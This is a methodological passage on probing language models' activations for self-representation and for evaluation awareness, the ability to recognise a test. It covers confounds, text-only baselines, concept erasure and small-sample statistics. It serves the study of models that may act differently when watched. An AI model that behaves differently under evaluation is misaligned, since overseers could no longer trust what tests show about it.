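The fine-tuned versions, which Hao and Ho plan to release, could also help control for lexical confounds. If a researcher gave two versions of one model the same prompt, the pronouns, topic and template would be identical, so any difference in activations would have to come from training. That difference might reflect the training texts' vocabulary rather than a self-representation, so the prompts should avoid words like "weights" and "goal".

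### Comparing the variants

Prompts that assign, withhold or deny an identity each presuppose something, so researchers can build a direction from each variant and compare the directions to find what they share. They should first print the full prompt the model receives, to check whether the template has added an identity. Each variant then needs its own control in the same format. All the prompts can end with the same sentence, such as "Reply in one sentence", so that the probe always reads the same final token.

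| Variant | Prompt | Control | Surface difference that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named identity | You are Llama, a language model trained by Meta. | You are Maria, a nurse trained in Leeds. | AI vocabulary |
| Question | Who are you? | Who is she? | "You" |
| No addressee | What is happening as this text is processed? | What is happening as this milk is processed? | "Text" and "milk" |
| Question in plain text | Who are you? | Who is she? | "You" |

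For each variant, the direction is the mean activation on several wordings of the prompt minus the mean on several wordings of the controls. Cosines between the directions roughly measure their overlap. The cosine between two directions computed from separate halves of one variant's wordings shows how high a value to expect for directions from the same variant. The direction for the question about processing may differ from the rest because such questions move models away from the assistant persona.

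Testing each direction on the other variants' prompts is more informative. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) ran a similar test with a preference direction trained only on the assistant persona, and the direction changed the choices of every other persona tested. The researchers also had to consider whether it tracked obedience to the persona prompt instead of preference, so successful transfer doesn't by itself show what the variants share.

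Choosing variants with different surface features narrows this down. The prompts in the named pair both contain "You are" but differ in AI vocabulary, while those in the question pair differ in "you" and contain no AI vocabulary. If the direction found with the named pair also separates "Who are you?" from "Who is she?", it can't be detecting the pronoun or the AI words, so the model must have connected "you" with a language model on its own.

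If this direction separated the questions with an AUROC of 0.85 in the chat template but 0.55 in plain text, the connection would seem to come from the template. An AUROC of 0.85 in both formats would suggest that it comes from the weights. A low value in plain text is harder to interpret, because without a template the model may process "Who are you?" as a line from a novel.

The direction could still represent any AI that somebody is addressing, which the film scene with the ship's computer can test.

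## Testing whether surface features alone predict the label

After building a set of prompts, a researcher can measure how well their surface features still predict the label. Research on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognize that someone is testing it, shows why this is useful. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B distinguished test prompts from deployment prompts (requests from ordinary users), including real-world examples of both. But test prompts usually look like tests, and many are multiple-choice questions, which few users write.

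### Evaluation context and benchmark format

Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two with a crossed design.

| Format | Evaluation context | Deployment context |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Questions from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | ShareGPT messages that DeepSeek-V3 rewrote as benchmark questions |
| Casual | Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | Opening messages of ShareGPT chats |

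MMLU, ARC and GSM8K are standard tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. ShareGPT is a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT, and MuTual tests reasoning about dialogues.

Devbunova trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B's last-token activations. The two-cell probe, which follows the usual method in this field, was trained only on ordinary benchmark questions and ordinary user messages. The four-cell probe was trained on all of the data. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluation at layer 24.

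| Probe | Benchmark questions | MuTual lines | User messages | Rewritten user messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-cell | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Four-cell | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The two-cell probe's labels depended almost entirely on format. On average, benchmark format raised its rate of "evaluation" labels by 97 percentage points, and evaluation context raised it by 2. For the four-cell probe, format raised the rate by 3 points and context raised it by 96.

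Prompt length can't explain the two-cell result, because Devbunova sampled user messages to match the lengths of the benchmark questions. Formal language doesn't explain it either. When DeepSeek rewrote user messages in an academic tone but left them free-form, the probe labelled almost none of them as evaluation.

DeepSeek had filled in answers in some of its rewrites, which nearly hid the effect. At first the probe labelled only 55 to 70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation, but removing the answers raised this to 94 to 95%. The probe reads the last token, where a rewrite ending in an answer probably looked unlike a benchmark question.

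### Did the four-cell probe learn context?

The results don't establish Devbunova's conclusion that the four-cell probe learned the underlying concept, because the source of each text determines its context label. A random 80/20 split put every source in both the training and the test data, so the probe could have learned to recognise MuTual's dialogue and DeepSeek's style of writing exam questions. MuTual lines are also shorter than the other prompts. And a user message could be in the training data while its rewrite, with the same content and label, was in the test data.

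The MuTual cell is particularly weak because Devbunova kept only the first turn of each dialogue, which removes the test question. Devbunova calls the result an approximation. The remaining line has little to make it an evaluation prompt except that it comes from MuTual.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which researchers use to test whether models refuse harmful requests. Both probes labelled 0% of them as evaluation. Recognising the source explains why the four-cell probe labelled every MuTual line as evaluation but none of these prompts. The model may not register these prompts as tests because they resemble requests from real users, but that wouldn't explain the MuTual result, since the opening line of a dialogue doesn't resemble a test either.

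High accuracy is easy to reach if each cell forms a tight cluster, because the probe then only has to divide four points in 4,096 dimensions. A flat boundary can split four points into any two groups, provided they don't lie in a single plane. A useful control would be to train a probe on a meaningless label that groups benchmark questions with user messages, and MuTual lines with rewrites. If that probe did about as well, the 100% and 7.2% would be weak evidence about context.

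Training on one row and testing on the other would be even more informative. A probe trained to tell MuTual from ShareGPT should not separate benchmark questions from DeepSeek's rewrites unless the two rows share some distinguishing feature.

Researchers can also avoid using different sources for the two labels. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* derived its direction from 16 pairs of prompts. Each pair posed the same task twice, once as a request for help and once with wording such as a reference to a benchmark. This removes the source confound, but words like "benchmark" can then predict the label.

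These doubts don't affect the result for the two-cell probe. That result shows that near-perfect accuracy on the usual comparison can come almost entirely from layout.

### The same design with "you"

For self-representation, the word "you" replaces benchmark format as the surface feature, and whether the prompt is about the model replaces evaluation context. The four prompts below, written for Llama 3.1, all use the same verb, which suits both people and models.

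| | About the model | About somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| With "you" | Where were you trained? | A patient asked me, "Where were you trained?" What should I say? |
| Without "you" | Where was Llama 3.1 trained? | Where was my physiotherapist trained? |

A study that compares "Where were you trained?" with the question about the physiotherapist uses the same two-cell design. If its probe has learned only the pronoun, it will label the patient's question as about the model and the question about Llama 3.1 as about somebody else.

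A probe trained on all four cells could correct both errors without learning anything about self-reference, just by associating "Llama" with the positive label and a quoted "you" with the negative one. It is again better to train on one row and test on the other. Every prompt in the top row contains "you" and no prompt in the bottom row does, so the pronoun can't explain transfer between them.

### A bag-of-words baseline

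A text-only baseline is a classifier that gets the text of each prompt but not the model's activations. The one in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), a study of probes for unsafe prompts, is typical. It counts the words in each prompt, scales down the counts of words that appear in most prompts, and fits a logistic regression with one weight per word. The researchers also trained classifiers on pairs of adjacent words, short runs of characters and prompt length alone, and compared the probe with the best text classifier. They used the same training and test splits for the text classifiers and the probe, so an easier set of test prompts couldn't favour either one.

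A classifier trained only on surface features can reveal a confound that a shuffled-label control misses. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe identified which of ten emotions a description conveyed with 63.6% accuracy, while a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%. That gap alone is not strong evidence of an internal representation, because a classifier using only word counts reached 54.6%. Chance was 10%, so word counts achieved 83% of the probe's margin over chance.

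Word counts alone sometimes predict the label almost as well as a probe on the activations. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), word counts detected Gemma 3 12B's sycophantic answers with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91 on two datasets, within 0.03 of the probe. In the set of test and deployment prompts that Noël examined, word counts predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.993. They do less well on sentiment, because the meaning of phrases like "not bad" depends on how the words combine. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts reached 0.83, while a method that uses activations reached 0.97.

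A tie between the baseline and the probe leaves open whether the probe relies on words. Prompts with misleading wording can help answer this. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used them to test probes that predicted which capabilities a request called for. On ordinary requests, the probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.0% and word counts scored 83.3%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the scores fell to 60.5% and 38.6%. The probe's lead roughly doubled, so it was using more than word counts, but its drop of 34 points suggests that it also relied on the usual wording.

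Small datasets make the probe look better than it should when it is compared with a text classifier. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, the text classifier for toxicity scored 0.904 with about 5,000 labelled examples but only 0.836 with 500. A study of self-representation with 40 prompts may get a low text-only score just because the classifier has seen too few words. The researcher can write more prompts of the same kind and train the text classifier on those as well.

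A stronger text classifier isn't always a better control. A model's activations are computed from the text, so a powerful enough text model could predict any label that the probe can. The prompts aren't flawed just because another language model can infer from the text that "What are you?" is about whoever receives it. Word counts are a useful control here because they don't capture what "you" refers to.

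It's even possible to write prompts on which word counts must fail:

- You are Llama, not Qwen. Where was Llama trained?
- You are Qwen, not Llama. Where was Llama trained?

Two prompts can contain exactly the same words even when only one asks about the model under its assigned name. A classifier that only counts words must give both the same score. Adding matching questions about Qwen prevents adjacent pairs such as "are Llama" from predicting the label, and half of the prompts should use "not Qwen but Llama" so that the order of the names doesn't predict it. A probe that succeeds on these prompts must be using how the words relate to one another. Its success would show that the model keeps track of an identity the prompt has assigned, but not that the model had one beforehand.

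### A probe on the input embeddings

Word counts treat "you" and "yourself" as unrelated, but the model's input embeddings, the vectors it gives each token before any layer has run, usually place such words close together. For an embedding baseline, the researcher averages these vectors over all the tokens in a prompt and trains the same kind of classifier as the probe on the result. The last token's embedding alone would be useless if every prompt ended with the same markup, because it would be identical across prompts. Input embeddings are computed before any attention, and averaging discards word order, so this baseline reflects which words are present but not what they mean together. In *From Encoding to Generation* it scored 54.5%, almost the same as word counts.

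*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) uses this baseline to re-examine a test of introspection that Li Ji-An and colleagues introduced in 2025. In that test, researchers score sentences by the model's activations along some direction and split the sentences into two groups by score. They then show the model a series of sentences labelled by group and ask it to label a new one. Ji-An and colleagues took success as evidence that models can monitor their own activations.

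The sentences described people's conduct, some of it unethical. In one version of the test, the labels were based on the direction along which the model's activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict the labels from the averaged input embeddings. Given the same number of examples as the model, these classifiers generally did about as well or better. The model could therefore have succeeded by using features of the sentences, without monitoring its own activations.

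In the other version, the direction came from a probe trained to detect whether the conduct was ethical, so a model could succeed just by judging the conduct. To prevent this, Singh and colleagues randomly shuffled the ethical and unethical labels before training the probe. The new direction still gives every sentence a score based on the model's activations, but the score no longer tracks ethics. A model that can read its activations could still learn from examples to predict labels based on this score, but Llama 3.1 8B and 70B did little better than always guessing the more common label.

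Random labels serve a different purpose here than in Hewitt and Liang's control task, where they show how much a probe can memorise. Here they create a new target with no obvious meaning. The model's failure to predict that target is weaker evidence against introspection than it may seem, because activations may hardly vary along a direction fitted to random labels. A model might monitor prominent features of its activations and still miss an arbitrary one. Singh and colleagues accept that models may have some form of introspection, and argue only that these tests don't demonstrate it.

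They also tested labels for how strongly a model's activations favour a fact it has learned over a false claim in the prompt, such as "the capital of France is Rome". A probe given only the embeddings of the two key words, here "France" and "Rome", predicted one set of these labels for Gemma 3 27B with 57% accuracy, compared with 48% for the model itself. The comparison is uneven because the probe trained on 450 examples and the model had 30, but it still shows that the two words carry information about the label.

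### Removing a pronoun direction

Text-only baselines show how much the pronoun could explain. To find out whether a probe needs it, researchers can remove the pronoun from the activations and test the probe again:

1. Write pairs of sentences that have nothing to do with AI and differ only in the pronoun and its grammar, such as "How do you peel a mango?" and "How does one peel a mango?"
2. At the layer and token that the probe reads, subtract the average activation without "you" from the average with it. This gives a pronoun direction, p.
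3. Remove p from the activations of the study's own prompts, as amnesic probing does: h′ = h − (h·p / ‖p‖²)p.
4. Check on fresh pairs that a newly trained probe can no longer detect "you".
5. Retrain the self-reference probe on h′, and compare its score with the score after removing a random direction.

The third step relies on a proof in *LEACE* (2023) that a linear classifier can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation. Before the removal, the average activations for the mango sentences with and without "you" differ by p. The formula subtracts p from that difference, making the two averages equal.

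*LEACE* also gives a version that changes the activations as little as possible. It rescales them so that every direction has equal variance, removes the relevant direction and then reverses the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) shows that the plain formula does the same thing only when the activations are already centred and rescaled in this way. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) prove in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that methods removing the same direction lead to identical predictions if the researcher retrains the linear probe without a penalty on large weights. The choice of method matters if the probe has such a penalty or if the researcher keeps the old probe.

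All of this assumes that the model encodes the pronoun along a direction. *Grammatical Person Representation in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a project to test whether models encode the difference between "I" and "you" linearly, and how changing that encoding affects their output. The project is motivated by how these words switch in conversation, where a user's "you" and the model's "I" both refer to the model. A direction built from "you" minus "I" could therefore mix grammar with who is speaking, so "one" or "she" is a better comparison.

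The guarantee also holds only for the sentences used to find the direction. If the model represents the "you" in the mango question differently from the "you" in "What are you?", removing the first will leave some of the second behind. The fresh pairs in step four should therefore include quoted questions where "you" refers to a particular person.

### When erasure removes too much

A researcher might try to solve that problem by finding the pronoun direction in the study's own prompts. If "you" appears in every prompt about the model and in no others, the labels for the pronoun and for self-reference are identical. Erasing the pronoun direction then also erases the information a linear probe needs to predict self-reference, so every retrained linear probe falls to chance, even if the model does represent itself.

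Partial overlap causes a less obvious version of the same problem. Suppose that "you" adds 2 to an activation along one axis, and that being about the model adds 1 along a second axis. "You" appears in 90 of 100 prompts about the model and in 10 of 100 other prompts. The average activation is (2, 0.9) with "you" and (0, 0.1) without it. The difference, (2, 0.8), is the apparent pronoun direction, and it includes part of the second axis, which represents being about the model. Removing this direction leaves a linear probe able to use only multiples of −0.8 × (first axis) + 2 × (second axis).

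| Prompt | Activation | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| What are you? | (2, 1) | 0.4 |
| What is Llama 3.1? | (0, 1) | 2.0 |
| How do you peel a mango? | (2, 0) | −1.6 |
| What is photosynthesis? | (0, 0) | 0 |

Being about the model adds 2.0 to a prompt's score, but after erasure "What are you?" scores only 0.4 above the question about photosynthesis, so erasure has hidden 80% of the effect. It also hasn't removed the pronoun's influence. The pronoun still lowers the score by 1.6, whether or not the prompt is about the model.

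*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable when two labels are correlated. No method can keep a linear signal for one label while removing the linear signal for the other both overall and within each class. The paper's solution is to measure the unwanted difference separately within each class and remove only those differences, without trying to remove the signal overall. In the example, both differences are (2, 0), so removing them leaves the self-reference axis intact. This method requires prompts in all four cells.

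The experiments used images. In chest X-rays, the researchers erased information about whether a chest tube was present, which is much more common in patients with a collapsed lung. Erasing this information across all patients made the collapsed lung harder to detect, yet the tube could still be detected among patients with the same diagnosis. Erasing it within each diagnosis recovered most of the lost performance. The proof applies to any activations, but how well the method works on pronouns in a language model is an open question.

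Holstege and colleagues found evidence that erasure can remove too much from a language model. They removed gender stereotypes about professions from Llama 3 8B and measured the effect on factual gender, as in "waiter" and "waitress". Before erasure, a one-unit rise in a word's factual score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 19.0. After erasure with LEACE, it multiplied them by 7.7. With their own method, which protects whatever varies with the information they want to keep, the figure was 13.4. But that method is a poor choice for controlling for pronouns. If "you" is more common in prompts about the model, it varies with self-reference, and the method would protect part of the confound.

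A drop in the score after erasure can be mistaken for evidence that the original probe depended on the erased concept. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes how this happens with a method that repeatedly trains a classifier for the unwanted concept and removes the direction it finds. If the concept and the target are correlated in the training data, the classifier also relies on features of the target, so the method removes those features too, which lowers the score.

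Even erasure within each class can remove the model's self-representation, because the word "you" may be what triggers it. Suppose "What are you?" activates a self-representation and "What is Llama 3.1?" doesn't. The difference between their activations then contains both the self-representation and the pronoun, so erasing that difference removes both.

The mango sentences are safer because their "you" refers to nobody in particular. If a probe fails after their direction is removed, but not after random directions are removed, it was probably relying on the pronoun. If it still works, the researcher can repeat the procedure with sentences that address the model on ordinary subjects, such as "You left the keys on the table." A probe that still works after this second removal doesn't need the linear trace of being addressed. If it fails only at this stage, the result is ambiguous, because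 the direction may encode both that somebody is being addressed and that the model is the one being addressed.

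## What a small set of prompts can and cannot show

Many self-representation experiments use a few dozen prompts or fewer. A probe can perfectly separate a set that small without finding a meaningful difference between the classes. Prompts that share most of their wording also provide less evidence than their number suggests.

### Forty prompts in 4,096 dimensions

A researcher who trains a probe on 40 prompts from Llama 3.1 8B has 40 points in a space of 4,096 dimensions. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to sort 40 prompts into two groups, or about a trillion. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many such groupings a flat boundary can produce. For p points in N dimensions, with a boundary through the origin, the number is

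S(p, N) = 2 Σ (p − 1 choose i), summed from i = 0 to N − 1

*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short derivation of the theorem. If there are no more activations than dimensions, a linear boundary exists for each of the 2ᵖ possible labellings of p activations, including a random one, as long as no activation is an exact weighted sum of the others.

Perfect accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence of a self-representation. Real activations behave much as the theorem predicts. In *RAPTOR* (2026), a linear classifier could fit small training sets without error in 152 of 168 combinations of dataset and layer.

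One remedy is to compress the activations to ten numbers each, without using the labels, before training the probe. Counting the probe's constant term as an eleventh dimension, only about one in 600 of the possible labellings can be produced by a flat boundary. Perfect separation would therefore be unlikely by chance, but a difference in pronouns between the classes could still produce it.

The usual remedy is to test the probe on new prompts. Cover's count implies that, after 40 training prompts, some boundaries that separate those prompts perfectly would label a typical new prompt as about the model, and others would not. The training method determines which boundary the probe uses. That boundary can still classify new prompts well because real activations cluster by meaning, a tendency Cover deliberately left out of the calculation.

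### Eighteen out of twenty

Suppose that the probe labels 18 of 20 new prompts correctly. The usual 95% interval, based on the normal distribution, runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. With 20 out of 20, it shrinks to a single point at 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small samples. For an observed share p̂ of n prompts, with z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

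[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 out of 20 this gives about 70% to 97%, and for 20 out of 20 it gives 84% to 100%.

Testing on only 20 prompts gives a wide interval, which makes it hard to show that a probe does better than a text-only baseline. Suppose that word counts label 15 of the prompts correctly, and the probe labels those 15 and three more correctly. If the two methods were equally good, all three disagreements would still favour the probe by chance one time in eight.

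Small sets of prompts are much better at exposing a confound than at ruling one out. If a probe labels ten out of ten questions to the ship's computer as being about the model, the confidence interval for its error rate on such questions runs from 72% to 100%, so the probe clearly isn't specific to the model. If it makes no errors on the ten, its true error rate could still be as high as 28%.

### Four pairs

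Matched pairs allow a simple test that doesn't assume a normal distribution. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the control's score from the test prompt's score. If the property under study had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The researcher therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs for these differences and counts how many give an average at least as large as the real one. According to *Multiple testing* (2026), Ronald Fisher first proposed this test and applied it to data collected by Charles Darwin.

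Four pairs of test and control prompts have 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations of signs, so even if every test prompt scores far above its control, the one-sided p-value can't fall below 1/16, or 0.0625. The smallest two-sided p-value is twice that, which *Certified Topological Interaction in Neural Representations* (2026) gives as 2/2ᶠ for F pairs. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least five pairs if it is one-sided and six if it is two-sided.

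If a study chooses the best of 32 layers, correcting for that choice by dividing 0.05 by 32 gives a threshold of 0.0016, which a one-sided test can't reach with fewer than ten pairs. A better method is to flip a pair's sign in all layers at once and compare the best layer's real score with the best layer's score after each flip. Five pairs can then be enough, because the smallest possible p-value is still 1/32.

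When a permutation test has few possible rearrangements, an effect size threshold chosen beforehand may be more useful than the p-value. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats coarse permutation tests as supporting evidence for such a threshold.

### Why paraphrases do not add up

"What are you?", "What exactly are you?" and "So, what are you?" are three prompts but hardly three independent tests. If a model responds oddly to one, it will probably respond oddly to all of them. A standard formula estimates how many independent prompts a set is worth:

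n_effective = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If n prompts are split into families of m similar wordings, and scores within a family have correlation ρ, the prompts are equivalent to n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent prompts. Forty prompts in four families of ten, with ρ = 0.8, are equivalent to 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 4.9 independent prompts. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that adjusting the usual confidence interval for clusters does not fix its coverage when the sample is small, so four families are a weak basis for conclusions whichever formula is used.

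Paraphrases also distort tests on new prompts if other versions of the same prompt are in the training data. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a study of memorised texts, found that a probe trained on one memorised text and one control reached 1.000 accuracy in every model because it learned the words. The researchers therefore held out one source text at a time, along with all 24 of its variants and all 24 variants of its control.

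Matched pairs cause the reverse problem. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset that contains each example twice, in nearly the same words but with opposite labels. A random split often put one version in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe tended to give the test version the training version's label. Accuracy at one layer was 0.244, well below chance. Keeping both versions on the same side of the split raised it to 0.56. A study that pairs "Where were you trained?" with "Where was she trained?" should do the same.

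Testing on held-out wordings can overturn a conclusion. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined a direction for honesty in several models. The direction had an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on questions in their original wording, but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases of a held-out set, even when the paraphrases only replaced words.

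The researcher also has to group prompts by whatever could reveal the label. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a dataset whose training and test sets shared no families of examples. Yet each of the 114,321 test rows contained a phrase that also appeared in the training set and determined the label. In a study of self-representation, questions about training, feelings and names might look like three families, but if every positive prompt contains "are you", holding out one family still leaves that phrase in the training set.

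*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out whole types of scenario, and *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) keeps all sentences from one template context together. A self-representation study could do both by holding out a whole family of questions in each round, along with its matched controls and all their paraphrases.

### One identity document and its paraphrases

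Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, shows how much the number of independent texts matters. The study uses a 609-word Russian document describing an AI agent called YAR, including its drives, memory and commands. Vasilenko wrote seven paraphrases of it and used seven documents of similar length and layout describing other agents, such as a financial analyst, a legal advisor and a fitness coach.

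Vasilenko ran each document through Llama 3.1 8B and averaged its activations over all tokens. The table lists average cosine distances (1 minus cosine similarity). The last column covers a later control, described below.

| Layer | Among the eight YAR documents | From YAR to seven other agents | From YAR to three agents with YAR's layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 0.0223 |
| 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 0.0258 |
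| 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 0.0182 |

The YAR documents were much closer to one another than to the other documents, with a reported Cohen's d above 1.88 at every layer and p-values below 10⁻²⁷. Gemma 2 9B gave similar results. Vasilenko interprets the cluster as "attractor-like geometry" produced by the agent's identity, but does not claim that the model's activations literally move towards a fixed point.

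The p-values are far too small because they were calculated as if the 84 distances were independent, when those distances come from only 15 documents. Each YAR document appears in 14 of the distances and each of the other agents' documents in eight, so one unusual document affects many of them. There are 6,435 ways to choose which eight of the 15 documents to label as YAR, so a test that relabels documents can't give a p-value below about 0.00016. Even that would only show that these documents differ, since all eight YAR documents describe the same agent and so give only one example of an identity.

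The reported effect size, by contrast, is understated. The usual formula divides the gap between the two groups' mean distances by the spread within the groups, which gives a d of 4.1 to 4.4. Vasilenko's values match a calculation that divides by the spread of all 84 distances together. That spread includes the gap, so with 28 distances in one group and 56 in the other, d cannot exceed 2.12.

Vasilenko concluded that shortening the documents strengthens the effect, because d at layer 8 was 3.09 when only the first 512 tokens of each document were kept. But a d above 2.12 must come from a different formula, so this value can't be compared with the one for full documents. The gap in distance fell as the documents got shorter, from 0.0154 for full documents to 0.0107 for 512 tokens and 0.0047 for 256.

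### Could shared topic words explain the cluster?

Differences in topic could explain much of the result. The paraphrases keep all the content of the original, including its user and its commands, while the other agents have different users and work in fields such as finance and law. An average over about 1,500 tokens will reflect those subjects whether or not the model represents any agent's identity.

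Vasilenko tested whether layout was responsible. Giving the seven other agents YAR's commands reduced their average distance from YAR by only 0.0009. Vasilenko then wrote documents for three agents, matching the 11 section headings, commands and length of YAR's document. Their distances are in the table's last column. Compared with the original controls, they close 24 to 34% of the gap in Llama, and in Gemma 26% at layer 8 but only 2% at layer 24. Layout therefore isn't the main cause, but the three agents were an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach, so the topic still changed along with the identity.

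Another check compared an 88-word summary of the YAR document with 30 random excerpts of about the same length. At layer 24 in Llama, the summary's distance from the average YAR document was 0.069, while the excerpts averaged 0.359. The summary was closer than all 30 excerpts at every layer tested. This rules out length as the explanation, but not topic, because a summary touches on every part of a document, while an excerpt may cover only memory or a list of commands. Five sentences taken from five different sections would match the summary's range of topics more closely.

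One earlier excerpt had a distance of 0.198 at layer 8, closer than the summary's 0.248. Vasilenko calls it unrepresentative of the 30 excerpts, which averaged 0.583 with a standard deviation of 0.034. It is 11 standard deviations below that average, which is a reason to check whether the method of choosing excerpts changed.

Two further results favour a general explanation. Seven paraphrases of the financial analyst's document also formed a tight cluster, and Vasilenko accepts that paraphrases cluster in general. The YAR cluster was somewhat tighter, but the YAR document was about four times as long, and averages over more tokens tend to be more alike. The effect also vanished when Vasilenko used only the last token. At layer 8, the YAR documents were on average 0.234 from each other and 0.238 from the other documents. Ending every document with the same question, such as "Who are you?",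 would test whether the model carries the described identity forward to the point where it has to answer.

Vasilenko, who contrasts knowing about an identity with operating as it, also gave the models a draft of the paper about YAR. In Llama at layer 24, the draft covered 65% of the distance between a neutral prompt and the YAR document. But an unrelated paper on protein folding covered 55%, so most of the shift came from reading a long paper, whatever its topic.

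The missing control would keep YAR's content but remove the identity, for example by presenting the same drives, memory and commands as a technician's notes on somebody else's software. If those notes joined the cluster, the cluster would reflect the document's topic rather than who the model is supposed to be. A text-only baseline that measures distances between word counts would be even easier to run.

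### Thirty-six framings of the same tasks

Vasilenko varied the wording of one identity but did not test whether directions built from different wordings agree. Noël tested this for evaluation awareness by presenting identical task texts with different announcements. The study paired each of six announcements of a test with each of six announcements of ordinary use, giving 36 pairs, or framings.

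Directions from separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, but directions from different framings had a cosine of only 0.37. Even a direction from a single task had a cosine of 0.9925 with the direction from all the tasks. The cosine across framings was still 0.35 when Noël read only the last token, so the low agreement did not come from averaging over the words of the announcements.

Framing also changed the conclusion about larger models. Noël scored each direction by how far the AUROC at its best layer was from 0.5 on a separate set of test and deployment prompts. The scores below are for four sizes of Qwen2.5 under three framings. All three use the same announcement of a test, in which human supervisors watch the session.

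| Announcement of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model serving an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the first announcement would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size, and one using the last would report that it shrinks. Over all 36 framings, 21 correlations were positive and 15 were negative. Two earlier studies reported opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within Noël's range.

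Four models are very few for a correlation, and in the last row the trend comes almost entirely from the smallest model. Noël calculates that noise alone would often produce a similar mixture of signs. The better evidence is that each framing's slope was reproducible. Slopes from separate halves of the scoring prompts had a correlation of 0.776, or 0.874 after adjusting for the halved sample, so the slope depends on the framing and not just on the choice of scoring prompts.

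### Generalizability theory

Noël analysed the scores with generalizability theory, a method from psychological testing. It estimates how much each choice in a measurement (a "facet"), such as the framing or the scoring prompts, contributes to the variance in the scores. The models account for only 0.8% of the variance in the Qwen2.5 scores.

A framing that raises every model's score equally does no harm to a ranking. The ranking suffers when one framing favours the small model and another the large one, which is an interaction between model and framing. For k framings and n blocks of scoring prompts, the generalizability coefficient is

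Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(mf)/k + σ²(mi)/n + σ²(res)/(kn)]

where σ²(m) is the variance between models, σ²(mf) is the interaction of model and framing, σ²(mi) is the interaction of model and scoring prompts, and σ²(res) is the rest. The coefficient is the share of the variance in the averaged scores that reflects stable differences between models. A common target is 0.80.

Suppose the four variances are 1, 12, 1 and 2. With one framing and one block of prompts, the coefficient is 1/16, or about 0.06. Using 100 blocks raises it only to 0.08, because σ²(mf) is divided by the number of framings, k, and not by the number of blocks, n. Ten framings with one block give 0.29, and 40 framings with ten blocks give 0.71.

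Noël's real ratio is close to the one in this example. The interaction between model and framing was 13.4 times as large as the interaction between model and scoring prompts. The coefficient was 0.018 with one framing and one block. Unlimited scoring prompts would raise it to 0.021, while unlimited framings would raise it to 0.541.

The number of framings needed depends on how much models really differ. Noël recommends about nine, assuming the true differences are as large as the published ones. With the differences measured in Qwen2.5, no number of framings would reach 0.80. A calculation that separates the two kinds of announcement puts the number needed at 56 announcements of a test. With the differences measured in a second family, OLMo-2, the number needed is ten.

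Nine is therefore a rough minimum for comparing models. The 0.8% isn't universal either, since the models' share was 3.2% in Qwen3 and 13.1% in OLMo-2, and each estimate comes from only four to six models. In all three families, framing interacts with the model more than the scoring prompts do.

The 36 framings also give less information than 36 independent framings would, because they reuse six announcements on each side. Treating them as independent raised the coefficient for the full design from 0.257 to 0.629. A study that crosses six questions about the model with six controls would have the same problem.

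Details that papers often omit can matter as much as the framing. Noël scored 12 versions of the published method that differed in choices such as which layers to include, which tokens to drop and how to encode line breaks. These choices accounted for 27.5% of the variance, more than any other component.

### The content-free direction

Even a reproducible score needs a baseline. The natural one is the score that the same procedure gives when its direction has no meaning. For prompts in matched pairs with activations aᵢ and bᵢ, Noël calculated

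d(s) = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

with each sᵢ randomly set to +1 or −1. If every sᵢ is +1, this is the ordinary difference of means. With random signs, the activations and the arithmetic stay the same, but the direction no longer points consistently from one condition to the other.

Content-free directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores for evaluation awareness. One reason is that the test and deployment prompts differed so much in format that many directions partly separated them. For Qwen2.5 7B, the published score was 0.190, while content-free directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were formatted. No model's published score exceeded the content-free average by two standard deviations in both formats.

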